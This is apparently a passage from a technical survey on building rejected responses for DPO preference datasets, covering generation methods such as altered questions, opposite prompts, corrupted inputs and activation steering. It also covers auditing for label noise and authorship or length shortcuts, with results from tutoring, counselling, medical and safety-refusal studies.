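In one exercise, the student has to write a function called `top_k` that returns the k largest numbers in a list. The student's code finds the largest number and tries to delete it with `pop()`, which deletes by position instead of by value. If the list contains the numbers 1 to 5, the code tries to delete the item at position 5. Python counts positions from 0, so there is no such item and the program crashes. The fix is to use `remove()`, which deletes by value. The instructor has just asked what might be wrong, and the student suspects `pop()`. In paraphrase, the possible next questions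 include:

| Type | Question |
|---|---|
| Chosen (one of four) | What does the Python documentation tell you about `pop()`? |
| Rejected: irrelevant | What would your function do with an empty list? |
| Rejected: repeated | What do you think is going wrong? |
| Rejected: direct | Is `pop()` really the right way to delete the largest number? |
| Rejected: premature | Could you try `remove()` in place of `pop()`? |

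Some of the four rejected questions are worse than others. The direct question reveals little, because the student has already named `pop()`, and some instructors might find it acceptable. The repeated question was good when it was first asked, so a model can learn to avoid it only by taking the conversation into account.

### What the Socratic results measure

Ashok Kumar and Lan trained a 7-billion-parameter Code Llama model with SFT on the instructors' questions and then with DPO on the pairs. They tested it on 16 dialogues, generating either the single most likely question (greedy decoding) or five random samples per turn. They compared the output with the instructors' questions using ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning.

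| Model | ROUGE-L (F1) | BERTScore (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, greedy | 17.2 | 36.8 |
| DPO, greedy | 17.1 | 40.3 |
| SFT, five samples | 17.1 | 41.1 |
| DPO, five samples | 18.3 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 17.6 | 45.2 |
| GPT-4, prompted to reason first | 8.1 | 19.5 |

DPO raised ROUGE-L by 1.2 points with five samples and lowered it by 0.1 with greedy decoding, both small differences on a small test set. The last row is a stronger reason for doubt, because the questions GPT-4 wrote after reasoning first have by far the lowest scores, although the dataset's creators judged them best when they read the outputs themselves. GPT-4 wrote many questions per turn, and the scoring counts each one that doesn't match an instructor's question as an error.

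Word overlap is also a very weak indicator of whether a question is valid. Suppose the instructor's question is "What does line 5 of your code do?" The premature question "What if line 5 of your code used remove()?" shares six words with it in the same order and scores 71 out of 100 on ROUGE-L. The valid question "Can you talk me through the loop?" shares no words with it and scores 0.

DPO may also have taught the model a shortcut, sounding human, because people wrote all the chosen questions and GPT-4 wrote all the rejected ones. In a published example about a factorial function, four of the DPO model's five samples open with "Okay" or "Alright", as a human instructor might, while none of the SFT model's do. This is only one example, but sounding more human would increase overlap with the instructors' questions without making the model's questions more valid.

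The same example also contains the best evidence for the method. Ashok Kumar and Lan judged only one of the SFT model's five questions to be valid, compared with most of the DPO model's. They left a systematic human evaluation to future work. Counting the four kinds of invalid question before and after DPO would have tested the method directly.

### A successor in mathematics tutoring

Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, used a similar method at a larger scale. They took 5,878 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems that language models had written and treated them as students' work. GPT-5 wrote a tutor's reply to each. GPT-4.1 then wrote five versions of each reply, each made worse on one criterion: factual accuracy, noticing the mistake, addressing the student's misconception, not revealing the answer, or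 clarity. This gave 29,390 pairs. Because GPT-4.1 worked from the good reply, the method falls between generating a poor response from scratch and editing a good one.

The researchers read the pairs and found that many of the replies meant to be less clear were just paraphrases, so they halved the weight of those pairs in the loss. Clarity is a matter of degree, unlike revealing the final answer, which a reply either does or doesn't do. When a defect is a matter of degree, a model asked to introduce it can easily produce a reply that is no worse.

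They trained two Qwen models and GPT-4.1-nano with SFT and then DPO, and varied whether the model also received the correct solution and a note on whether the student was right. GPT-5 judged the factual accuracy of 1,000 replies from each version. Some of the results, in percent, are:

| Model and training | All replies | Student wrong | Student right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, dialogue only: SFT | 46.3 | 21.5 | 69.1 |
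| Qwen3-8B, dialogue only: DPO | 48.4 | 42.2 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, with solution and note: SFT | 59.7 | 39.7 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, with solution and note: DPO | 60.1 | 42.6 | 76.2 |
| The same, with 20,000 more pairs | 70.1 | 57.0 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, with solution and note: SFT | 84.4 | 75.6 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, with solution and note: DPO | 66.7 | 70.6 | 63.2 |

Training on the original DPO pairs raised accuracy in seven of the nine combinations of model and input when the student was wrong, but lowered it in eight of the nine when the student was right. This is probably because every pair concerned a wrong solution, so the chosen reply always treated the student as mistaken. The SFT data did include correct solutions, but DPO could still teach a model to find fault with correct work. Adding pairs in which the rejected reply invents a mistake in a correct solution would counteract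 this.

Petukhova and colleagues designed the 20,000 extra pairs after reading the trained model's answers. The model often copied a wrong number from the problem or the student's work, so they made new rejected replies by changing numbers in the reference replies. Accuracy rose by 10 points, compared with 0.4 points from the original pairs. They did not try adding 20,000 more pairs of the original kind, so the larger amount of data may account for some of the gain, but the result favours pairs that target an error the model makes.

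In a small human evaluation, ten annotators, mostly from language-technology research, preferred the final model's reply to GPT-5's in 54.3% of comparisons, but to the SFT model's in only 35.3%. They could also rate two replies equally good or equally poor, so the 35.3% figure does not mean that they preferred the SFT model's reply in most comparisons.

### Answering a slightly different question

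A model can also produce a bad response by trying to write a good answer to a different request. In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024), a model first answers a user's request normally, which gives the chosen response. It is then prompted to write a closely related request with a different meaning, along with a high-quality answer to that new request. This second answer becomes the rejected response to the original request.

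Suppose the patient asks, "I take warfarin. Is ibuprofen safe for my sore back?" The modified question could be "I take no other medicines. Is ibuprofen safe for my sore back?" A good answer to the modified question says that a healthy adult can usually take ibuprofen for a few days at the dose on the packet. That answer is friendly, fluent and correct for the modified question, but dangerous for the patient who asked the original one. A model could make the same mistake by overlooking the warfarin.

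Tone and structure stay much the same, because one model writes both responses as helpful answers. The method suits producing answers that miss a condition or address the wrong issue, but not answers that are dismissive or reveal too much. The change to the question must also affect what counts as a good answer. If the modified question gives the patient's age as 41 instead of 40, the "bad" answer will be just as good. *Thomson* uses a similar idea, with rejected legal rules that are real law on a different issue.

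Wang and colleagues used the pairs to train a judge, a model that compares two answers and explains which is better. They built pairs from 20,582 requests that called for reasoning. For each pair, a model wrote 15 judgements, and the researchers kept one that picked the intended winner. If none did, they dropped the pair. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on these judgements and then repeated the process with the improved judge. The model's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of how well judges pick the better response, rose from 75.4 to 88.3 after five rounds.

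After one round of training, the judge scored 83.8 when the bad answers came from altered questions and 80.7 when they came from asking directly for a bad answer. Both methods clearly improved on the starting score. It is uncertain whether the advantage of altered questions would carry over to DPO, because a judge learns to recognise bad answers, while a DPO model has to avoid writing them.

### Giving one model opposite prompts

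Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, prompted one model for both a harmless and a harmful reply, and labelled the reply to the harmless prompt as better without looking at either. In one example, the user wants to make a damaging claim about someone. The harmless prompt produced a warning about the consequences, and the harmful prompt produced encouragement to go ahead.

Yang and colleagues recommend making the two prompts as similar as possible in form, ideally differing by a single word, so that the responses differ in the intended quality and little else. They think this often matters more than making the instructions strongly opposed.

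RLCD used the pairs to train a reward model, then used that model to improve a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning. The main comparison was with RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), in which a model writes two responses to the same prompt and then judges which is better. People compared the trained models on a scale where 4.5 means no difference. When the 7-billion-parameter model had also written the pairs, RLCD scored 5.62 on harmlessness and 5.88 on helpfulness against RLAIF. When a 30-billion-parameter model had written them, the scores fell to 4.71 and 4.51.

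Another comparison, with SFT on only the responses to the positive prompt, comes closer to testing what the rejected responses add. With pairs from the 7-billion-parameter model, people rated RLCD and SFT almost equal on harmlessness (4.51 to 4.49) but clearly preferred RLCD on helpfulness (5.73 to 3.27). RLCD did better on both in GPT-4's evaluation. However, RLCD also added reinforcement learning, so the gain does not come only from the rejected responses.

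A model may not follow the prompt. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that the positive prompt may not produce the better response, because the model can misunderstand instructions and sampling is random. Its method therefore also has the model score the responses, again using a pair of opposite prompts. Yang and colleagues had earlier used a model to relabel the same responses. When the smaller model did the relabelling, GPT-4 preferred the results with the original labels in 76% to 89% of comparisons. With the larger model, the two kinds of label worked about equally well. Weak models were evidently better at following opposite prompts than at judging the responses. Current models judge much better, so there is less reason to trust the prompt alone.

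More seriously, opposite prompts can create shortcut features. In *ICON²*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train Llama 3 and Qwen 2 models on responses to opposite system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Within the first few checkpoints, both models could tell chosen from rejected responses at least 97% of the time. Yet Llama 3's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose only from 5.59 after SFT to 5.90, and Qwen 2's fell from 9.95 to 9.75. The researchers suggest that the models learned superficial differences, such as polite phrases in one set of responses and curt replies in the other.

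The prompts may help explain the different outcomes. One negative prompt in *ICON²* calls for responses that might be useless, untruthful, offensive, vague and boring, among other faults. A response written to have all these faults is easy to spot without understanding the subject. RLCD's one-word contrasts avoid some of this problem, and its reinforcement learning stage trains the model on its own new responses instead of the prompted ones.

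Another option is to use a special prompt only when generating the chosen response, as Li and colleagues did for refusals. The rejected response is then a natural failure, and only the chosen one can carry traces of the special prompt.

### Corrupting the information behind the response

Many responses depend on background information, such as a patient's record. If a developer changes the record and leaves the instructions alone, the model will write a sensible response to false information.

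In *Eeyore*, Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) generated poor responses from scratch to train a model that plays a client with depression, so that trainee counsellors can practise. The model receives a profile listing the client's circumstances, the severity of each symptom and habits of thought. After SFT on 3,042 real conversations, its replies matched 96.0% of the attributes in the profile on average. Two ordinary replies therefore usually made a poor preference pair, because both were good or had only slight flaws.

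To widen the gap, the researchers changed 30% of the profile's attributes, for example from a severe symptom to a mild one, and had the model reply again. The reply based on the true profile became the chosen response. Suppose the profile lists severe sleep problems and the counsellor asks about sleep. With the true profile, the client might say, "I'm awake till four most nights." With sleep problems changed to mild, the client might say, "It takes me a bit longer to drop off, but I'm fine." Both replies sound like the same person, but only the second contradicts the true profile.

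However, the change affects the reply only if it bears on the question. Altering the client's occupation will probably make no difference to an answer about sleep. Liu and colleagues therefore applied two filters, which reduced 4,778 pairs to 1,933:

- **Fit with the profile.** GPT-4o scored each reply against the profile used to write it, and the reply from the true profile had to score higher.
- **Plausibility.** The average probability per token of the chosen reply, given the true profile, had to be less than twice that of the rejected reply.

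The first filter rejects any reply that follows the altered profile perfectly, because no other reply can score higher, even though the method is meant to produce such replies. Scoring both replies against the true profile would test the contradiction directly. The second filter removes replies that the model would hardly ever write, but it is lenient, since a 30-token reply can pass even if it is up to a billion times less likely than the chosen one.

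After the model was trained on these pairs with DPO, ten mental health professionals chatted with it and chose between two replies at each turn. They gave 317 judgements, of which 82.0% expressed a clear preference. The researchers kept 250 for a second round of DPO. The model had not been asked to write the rejected replies in this round badly, so the synthetic pairs taught it the broad differences between good and poor replies, and the experts spent their time on finer ones.

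In the final test, 15 counsellors and psychology students rated Eeyore, an 8-billion-parameter model, above two systems based on GPT-4o on all five measures, although not every difference was statistically significant. The researchers did not test the training stages separately, so it is unknown how much the altered profiles contributed.

The method is easy to apply in other fields that work from records. A developer could delete warfarin from a medication list before a model writes the discharge advice, or change a date before it drafts a legal letter. The resulting error is specific and affects everything that depends on the altered fact, whereas a single edit to the finished text might leave some of those parts unchanged.

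### Steering the model's activations

Chen and colleagues proposed an alternative to opposite prompts that changes the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer computes while processing text. They first looked for a direction that corresponds to a quality such as honesty:

1. Run 1,024 requests through the model twice, once with a system prompt asking for an honest assistant and once with one asking for a dishonest assistant.
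2. At each layer, subtract the activations at the last token of the second input from those of the first.
3. Use principal component analysis, which finds the main direction of variation, to reduce the 1,024 differences to one direction $u$ per layer.

The model then answers each request twice without these system prompts. At every token, and in roughly the middle third of its layers, the activation $z$ becomes

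$$\hat z = z + \gamma u$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. The researchers used $\gamma = 0.1$ for the chosen response and $-0.05$ for the rejected one. They found directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and general quality, and steered each request along the one that best matched its own activations.

Adjusting the steering strength gives fine control over how bad the rejected response is. With positive steering fixed at 0.1, a reward model scored the chosen response higher in 93.5% of pairs when negative steering was set to $-0.05$, and in 99.8% when it was set to $-0.5$. Chen and colleagues chose the weaker setting because a model learns little from pairs with an obvious gap in quality. They found suitable values using 100 requests and less than an hour on one GPU.

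Steering along the general direction alone gave Llama 3 a score of 16.07 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 5.90 for opposite system prompts. Training accuracy also rose more slowly, from 56% at the first checkpoint to 86% at the last, so the pairs were harder to tell apart. Using all four directions raised the score to 23.22. The usual method of sampling five responses and ranking them with a reward model scored 16.52, but on different requests. When both methods used the same 20,000 requests, steering scored 18.0 and ranking 16.0, so the choice of requests probably explains much of the earlier 6.7-point gap.

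The experiments steer models towards broad qualities such as dishonesty, and do not show whether a direction exists for a narrow professional error such as missing a drug interaction. A developer could look for one by contrasting prompts that do and do not tell the model to check for interactions. Steering also requires access to the model's weights, so it cannot be used on models available only through a company's interface.

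### Using a weaker model

The simplest method is to ask a weaker model the same question. This is enough for delta learning, but the developer can't target a particular defect, and everything else about the response changes too.

In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, which built its pairs this way, DPO helped mainly after SFT. The table gives average scores over ten African languages on ChrF++, which measures overlap in words and in short runs of letters:

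| Model | Start | DPO only | SFT only | SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 25.5 | 25.9 | 28.5 | 30.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.8 | 28.1 | 34.0 | 35.9 |

The paper's explanation is that DPO adjusts preferences but does not supply missing knowledge of a language. A model that can barely explain a word in Tigrinya gains little from learning that another model explains it even worse. The paper also acknowledges that overlap measures do not capture teaching quality. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, Llama's average rating rose from 58.5 to 69.9 after both SFT and DPO. The main results include no such rating for SFT alone, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from DPO.

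A weak model will sometimes answer well, especially on easy questions. Scoring the candidate responses before pairing them, as in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, avoids labelling those good answers as dispreferred.

### Choosing a method

To produce a specific factual error, it is usually best to start by corrupting the input or altering the question, because the model still writes naturally and the developer knows what is wrong. Asking the model for a named defect suits faults of manner or teaching practice. Opposite prompts and steering suit broad qualities, and a weaker model provides a baseline with little effort.

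In most of these studies, a model also wrote the chosen responses. When an expert writes them instead, none of the six methods produces poor responses that closely match their style. A developer can reduce the mismatch by having the model restate the expert's content in its own words, as Hu and colleagues did for radiology reports, and using that version as the chosen response. The style column below assumes that a model writes the chosen response. The ratings are judgements based on studies that used different models and tests.

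| Method | Control over the defect | Realism | Style match | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named defect | High, if the model complies | Varies with the defect | Medium | Low, plus a check of each response |
| Altered question | Medium; mostly missed conditions and wrong issues | High | High | Low |
| Opposite prompts | Low; broad qualities only | Low if the prompt invites caricature | Low to medium | Low |
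| Corrupted input | High for facts in the input | High | High | Low, but needs structured background information |
| Activation steering | Low for the type of defect, high for its severity | Medium | Medium to high | Low per response, but needs the model's weights and some set-up |
| Weaker model | Very low | Real errors, but a weaker model's | Low | Very low |

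## Checking that rejected responses are bad for the intended reason

A model told to write a bad answer sometimes writes an acceptable one, and training on that pair then penalises good text. In other pairs, the rejected response is bad, but it also differs from the chosen one in a way that is easier to learn than quality, such as length or authorship. The training loss doesn't reveal either problem, because it can fall just as smoothly on a flawed dataset.

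### Why models fail to be bad

When Ashok Kumar and Lan had GPT-4 write invalid tutoring questions, 27% were acceptable. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which presents a model that evaluates other models' answers, reports a similar problem. In that work, a model wrote critiques arguing for an assigned verdict, either right or wrong. The critique failed to match its assigned verdict in 23.7% of the wrong cases and 0.8% of the right ones, which suggests that models have difficulty mainly with producing errors deliberately.

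Safety training is part of the reason models don't always produce the flaw a developer asks for. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had language models play 800 fictional characters at four moral levels. Average fidelity to the character fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, with the steepest drop, from 3.14 to 2.71, between flawed but good characters and selfish ones. A language model did the scoring, so the exact figures may be inaccurate. The models also often replaced manipulation with open aggression. In counselling data, a developer who asks for a subtly controlling reply may therefore get an insult, which is bad but not for the intended reason.

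A model's knowledge can also make its deliberately bad responses better than intended. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model prompted to act as a novice cannot "unknow" what it has learned, so expert habits still shape its mistakes. Teachers in research reviewed by *StudentSim* (2026) found simulated students too attentive and their language too sophisticated. In the warfarin example, a model might recommend ibuprofen as instructed but then add "but check with your pharmacist if you take other medicines", which makes the advice much less harmful.

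### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 candidates, of which 270 are acceptable and 730 are bad. A filter that removes 90% of the acceptable ones and wrongly drops 10% of the bad ones keeps 27 and 657. That leaves 27 wrong labels among 684, or 3.9%. Other filters would do as follows:

| Acceptable candidates removed | Bad candidates wrongly dropped | Bad kept | Acceptable kept | Wrong labels |
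|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 730 | 270 | 27% |
| 50% | 10% | 657 | 135 | 17% |
| 90% | 10% | 657 | 27 | 3.9% |
| 90% | 40% | 438 | 27 | 5.8% |

Removing acceptable responses from the rejected set matters much more for label accuracy than keeping every bad one, so a strict filter is usually worth the extra candidates that have to be generated. But the bad responses it removes will likely tend to be the subtly flawed ones, which are the near-miss negatives the developer wanted most.

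When an acceptable candidate is wrongly labelled as bad, the result is usually a tie, because the expert response is still at least as good. A tie is less harmful than a reversed pair, but with no difference in quality, the model can learn only differences in style.

*Refined Direct Preference Optimization with Synthetic Data for Behavioral Alignment of LLMs* (Gallego, 2024) keeps noisy pairs and changes the loss instead. In its safety data, the noise was in the chosen responses, which were revisions, and about 18% of them failed a safety check. An outside model scores both responses, and the scores give a probability $\tau$ that the label is right. The loss weights the stated order by $\tau$ and the reverse order by $1-\tau$, so the pair stops changing the model once the model's own preference probability reaches $\tau$. Safety scores rose from 0.94 with ordinary DPO to 0.98 for one model,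 and from 0.86 to 0.96 for another. GPT-3.5 both corrected the labels and graded the results, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

### Model judges

Having a judge pick the better response does not show whether the worse one has the intended defect. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, checked for the defect directly in answers from medicine, law and other fields. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a good response that met every item on a list of criteria, then a version of about the same length meant to break only certain items. GPT-4.1 checked that the second version broke those items and still met all the others. If either check failed, GPT-4.1 explained the error and Gemini tried again. People who reviewed 100 of the results agreed with the labels in 92% of cases.

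The same procedure works for expert responses, but the judge should also check these responses against the list, since an expert may have left something out.

Judges are likely to be least reliable when the rejected response has a single defect. In Li and Ma's data on following complex instructions, base models (models without post-training) picked the better of two responses 74.8% of the time on average when the worse one broke five criteria, and 53.2% when it broke only one. A current judge would do far better, but the same pattern probably holds.

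General quality scores are a poor way to check that a rejected response has the intended defect. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative and persuasive writing that had no grammatical errors, factual mistakes or length differences. Conventional reward models picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Models that wrote out an assessment before choosing did about 30% better, though their accuracy varied widely by genre.

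### Expert spot checks

Experts should see the two responses in random order, without labels, and say which is better and what is wrong with the worse one. The explanation matters because a pair can have the right label for an unintended reason. In SYNFAC-EDIT, raters nearly always preferred the undamaged summary, yet judged only 54% of GPT-4's edits harmful.

Checking works best while the generation prompt can still change. *When2Call* (2025), which introduces a dataset about when a model should use software tools, reports a manual check of about 10% of the synthetic data after each revision of the prompt. In the final round, 94% of 150 answers passed but only 82% of 100 questions did. When asked to write a question that the available tool could not answer, which was one of the harder tasks, the model occasionally wrote one that the tool could answer.

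The sample needed depends on the error rate the developer wants to rule out. This table gives the number of randomly chosen pairs an expert must read to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below a limit:

| Errors found | Limit of 10% | Limit of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 pairs | 59 pairs |
| 2 | 61 pairs | 124 pairs |
| 5 | 103 pairs | 208 pairs |

The developer should fix the sample size and the permitted number of errors beforehand, because reading more pairs until the count looks good invalidates the guarantee. A dataset with 3.9% wrong labels passes the test about four times in five with 103 pairs and a limit of 10%, but less than one time in five with 208 pairs and a limit of 5%, even though its true rate is below 5%. For a dataset of only a few hundred pairs, it may be simpler to have an expert read them all. In Li and Ma's check, 8 disagreements in 100 are compatible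 with a true rate of about 4% to 15%.

Errors also cluster by type of defect. Petukhova and colleagues found that many replies meant to be unclear were just paraphrases, a problem that an overall error rate could hide. The sample should therefore include enough pairs for each defect on the list, especially the dangerous ones.

At least two experts should read part of the sample, to show whether the defect is clear enough to judge. Raw agreement can mislead when nearly every response is bad. Suppose two pharmacists each call 95 of 100 rejected responses bad and agree on 92 of the 100. Two people who labelled at random at those rates would agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

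$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.16$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Despite 92% observed agreement, the pharmacists barely agree on which responses are acceptable. Mixing in known good responses until they make up half the sample gives a better test. Chance agreement is then about 50%, so 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84.

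### When authorship predicts the label

If people write every chosen response and a model writes every rejected one, a reader who can recognise machine text can label the pairs without knowing the subject. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) ran Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, on pairs that compare writing quality. Pangram was nearly perfect on one test that paired human text with machine text, but close to chance on pairs where both texts had the same kind of author. People can also learn to recognise machine text. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), 19 annotators told human from machine text 87.6% of the time across nine languages.

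DPO training strongly favours learning an authorship cue like this, because the cue is the same in every pair while the medical point varies, so the updates for the cue add up. Once style alone gives the chosen response a large enough margin over the rejected one, the model stops learning the medical point from that pair.

What the model learns depends on how the experts write. *When Less Is More* (2026) reports that very short replies are common in human counselling dialogues and rare in synthetic ones. If the human replies were chosen over the synthetic ones, a very short reply would nearly always be the chosen one, and a model could learn to say little even to someone who needs an answer. Pharmacists who type quickly might teach it to drop capital letters or write "pt" for "patient". It would pick up a cold or hurried tone from experts in the same way.

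Planned defects can also create cues. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) used GPT-4o to write rejected responses, each with an error type chosen at random from a list of 12 that included spelling and grammatical errors. Those two types should account for about a sixth of the pairs, and a model can rank these pairs correctly without medical knowledge. Few current models need 20,000 pairs to learn spelling, although it is part of quality.

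Sounding human can also be a harmful side effect, because readers don't always prefer it. In *LLUMI*'s evaluation, participants rated the DPO model's replies about twice as high for empathy as the original community replies.

Even when rejected responses are correctly labelled as bad, a model can learn to recognise them by who wrote them instead of by what is wrong with them. For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, seven specialists in Islamic thought spent about a year collecting data and marked the rejected responses unacceptable themselves. In blind comparisons, experts preferred the model trained on the specialists' SFT data in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. Adding the preference pairs produced a split of only 28.0% to 20.9%, which was not statistically significant. The model may have partly learned to tell expert writing from model writing, since experts wrote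 most of the chosen responses and models wrote the rejected ones. SFT may also have left little room for improvement.

### A controlled comparison of sources

The most direct evidence comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO to refuse harmful requests, using the same 10,000 prompts each time and changing only where the responses came from. They then measured how often 100 harmful test requests succeeded. Three of their datasets are especially useful to compare:

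| Model | Chosen: picked by people. Rejected: the model's own | Both from the original dataset, ranked by people | Both the model's own, ranked by a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51% | 22% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 27% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 31% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 56% | 25% | 3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 41% | 29% |

In the first two datasets, models wrote the chosen responses and people selected them. Replacing the original rejected responses with the model's own raised the attack success rate by 27 to 37 percentage points.

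Pairing GPT-4o's responses with the model's own was about as bad, with success rates of 30% to 66%. On those pairs, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier separated chosen from rejected responses with almost no overlap. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned superficial cues. All the datasets gave similar results on general benchmarks, however.

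Label noise is another possible explanation. Nobody checked that the model's own response was worse than the preferred one, and because these models had already had some safety training, some of their refusals may well have been labelled as rejected. The experiment therefore supports checking both authorship and labels, but it does not show which did more harm.

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the cue by fixing one visible difference at a time, but the problem remained. For pairs with an initial success rate of 51%, matching average lengths lowered it to 49%, cleaning up formatting raised it to 60%, and keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores raised it to 53%.

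### Human-written and self-generated refusals

The chosen response can cause problems even when the rejected one is bad. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (July 2026), Li and colleagues replaced human-written refusals with self-generated ones because the SFT model gave the human ones such low probability that training towards them harmed it. They publish no figures for the comparison, so it is unknown how much more often the model refused or how much it forgot.

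The published example suggests a further reason. The request is for instructions on creating a computer virus. The human-written refusal has an apology, a statement that the model cannot answer for now and an invitation to ask another question, so it would fit any request. The model's own refusal names what it will not help with. Training a model towards a generic refusal could easily teach it to refuse in general, whoever wrote the refusal. A fairer test of whether authorship matters would use human refusals written for each request.

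### Three audits

Before training, the developer can measure how well surface properties predict which response is labelled as chosen. Length is the easiest to test. The developer counts how often the chosen response is longer, then fits a small classifier on length alone to catch less obvious patterns. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models trained on harmful preferences, gives an example of this audit. In its 1,000 medical pairs, chosen responses averaged 221 tokens and 5.76 hedging words, while rejected ones averaged 235 tokens and 5.85 hedging words. A control dataset was much less balanced. Its chosen responses were 29% longer, and 41% of them had an exclamation mark, while none of the rejected ones did. Guessing by that mark alone would identify the chosen response about 70% of the time.

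For the second audit, the developer trains a classifier on the responses with the prompts hidden and tests it on responses to new prompts. High accuracy suggests a problem but doesn't prove one, because some answers are bad whatever the question. To separate wording from content, the developer can repeat the test with style features only, or after one model has paraphrased both the preferred and rejected responses. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checked its synthetic pairs in this way. It measured word overlap, fitted a logistic regression on style alone, and confirmed that reward models kept their preferences after paraphrasing.

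The third audit tests whether a trained model relies on the cue by varying style independently of quality. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes how the benchmark RM-Bench does this. A language model rewrites each response in plainer styles, so that the good and bad answers each have a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. In some pairs the good answer has the more elaborate style, in others the styles match, and in the hard pairs the bad answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that relies on length or formatting does well when the good answer is more elaborate and badly on the hard pairs.

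For expert data, the equivalent hard pair sets a good answer in the model's style against a bad one in the expert's. About 100 such pairs are enough to reveal a large problem. A reward model can score them directly, and for DPO the implicit reward does the same job. The invented accuracies below show four possible outcomes:

| Test | Balanced data | Cue learned | Cue present, little used | Labels too noisy |
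|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 52% | 84% | 57% | 51% |
| Responses with prompt hidden | 60% | 98% | 96% | 54% |
| Trained model: good expert, bad model | 90% | 99% | 95% | 58% |
| Trained model: same style on both sides | 88% | 61% | 85% | 56% |
| Trained model: good model, bad expert | 86% | 20% | 78% | 55% |

In the second column of results, the trained model scores best on pairs like those it trained on, but picks the wrong answer four times in five when style and quality conflict. An accuracy below 50% on these crossed pairs means that style usually outweighs quality. The next column shows why a high score with the prompt hidden is not enough reason to reject a dataset. The last column shows no shortcut, but the model has learned almost nothing, so the labels or the defects need rechecking.

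Slight imbalances are also worth checking for. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from the training data of several reward models. Where only one response used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Yet when the researchers added jargon to otherwise similar answers, the reward models disagreed with most human raters on more than half the pairs. Some of this bias could have come from the underlying language models rather than the training data.

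### Remedies and what they cost

Having one model rewrite both responses removes most of the authorship cue. Both need rewriting because changing only the expert's response would leave its own traces. Bharadwaj and colleagues built their test pairs in a similar way. A model rewrote a response to add a bias, then rewrote the result to remove the bias, and they compared the two rewrites. Rewriting loses the expert's own voice. The model may also correct the planted error or drop a warning from the good answer, so the pair needs checking again. Using a single author doesn't guarantee a clean pair either. GPT-4.1 wrote both sides of the COPES data in *Aligning with Lived Experience*, but the instruction to give illogical advice still left its mark on every rejected response.

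Matching lengths is easy if the generation prompt sets a target, as Li and Ma's did. But it can remove real information, since a good answer is often longer because it contains the warning that the rejected one lacks. Matching formatting can also remove information. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which studies a French site where people vote between chatbots, finds that votes alone cannot show whether clear structure merely sways readers or makes an answer better.

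Suppressing length can make other problems worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, added a length penalty to the reward while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the drop. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which in medicine would be worse than long answers. A penalty during reinforcement learning is a stronger intervention than matching lengths in a dataset, but the result is a good reason to check confidence as well as length after either one.

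A developer can also add pairs that penalise the cue directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o add a bias, such as vagueness, to rejected responses and trained reward models to prefer the original chosen ones. Average disagreement with human raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with no loss on a general benchmark. But the models overcorrected on two of the five biases. For list formatting, where they had been close to human preferences, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

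The most thorough remedy is to add pairs in which a good model-written response is chosen and a poor human-written one is rejected. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which an expert wrote the chosen response and a model wrote the rejected one. Adding 250 reversed pairs lowers the accuracy of guessing by authorship from 100% to 80%. If the trained model used only authorship, its average loss could not fall below 0.50, so learning the content would still reduce the loss. Adding 250 pairs in which both responses have the same author would instead lower the accuracy only to 90%. Making authorship completely uninformative would take 1,000 reversed pairs.

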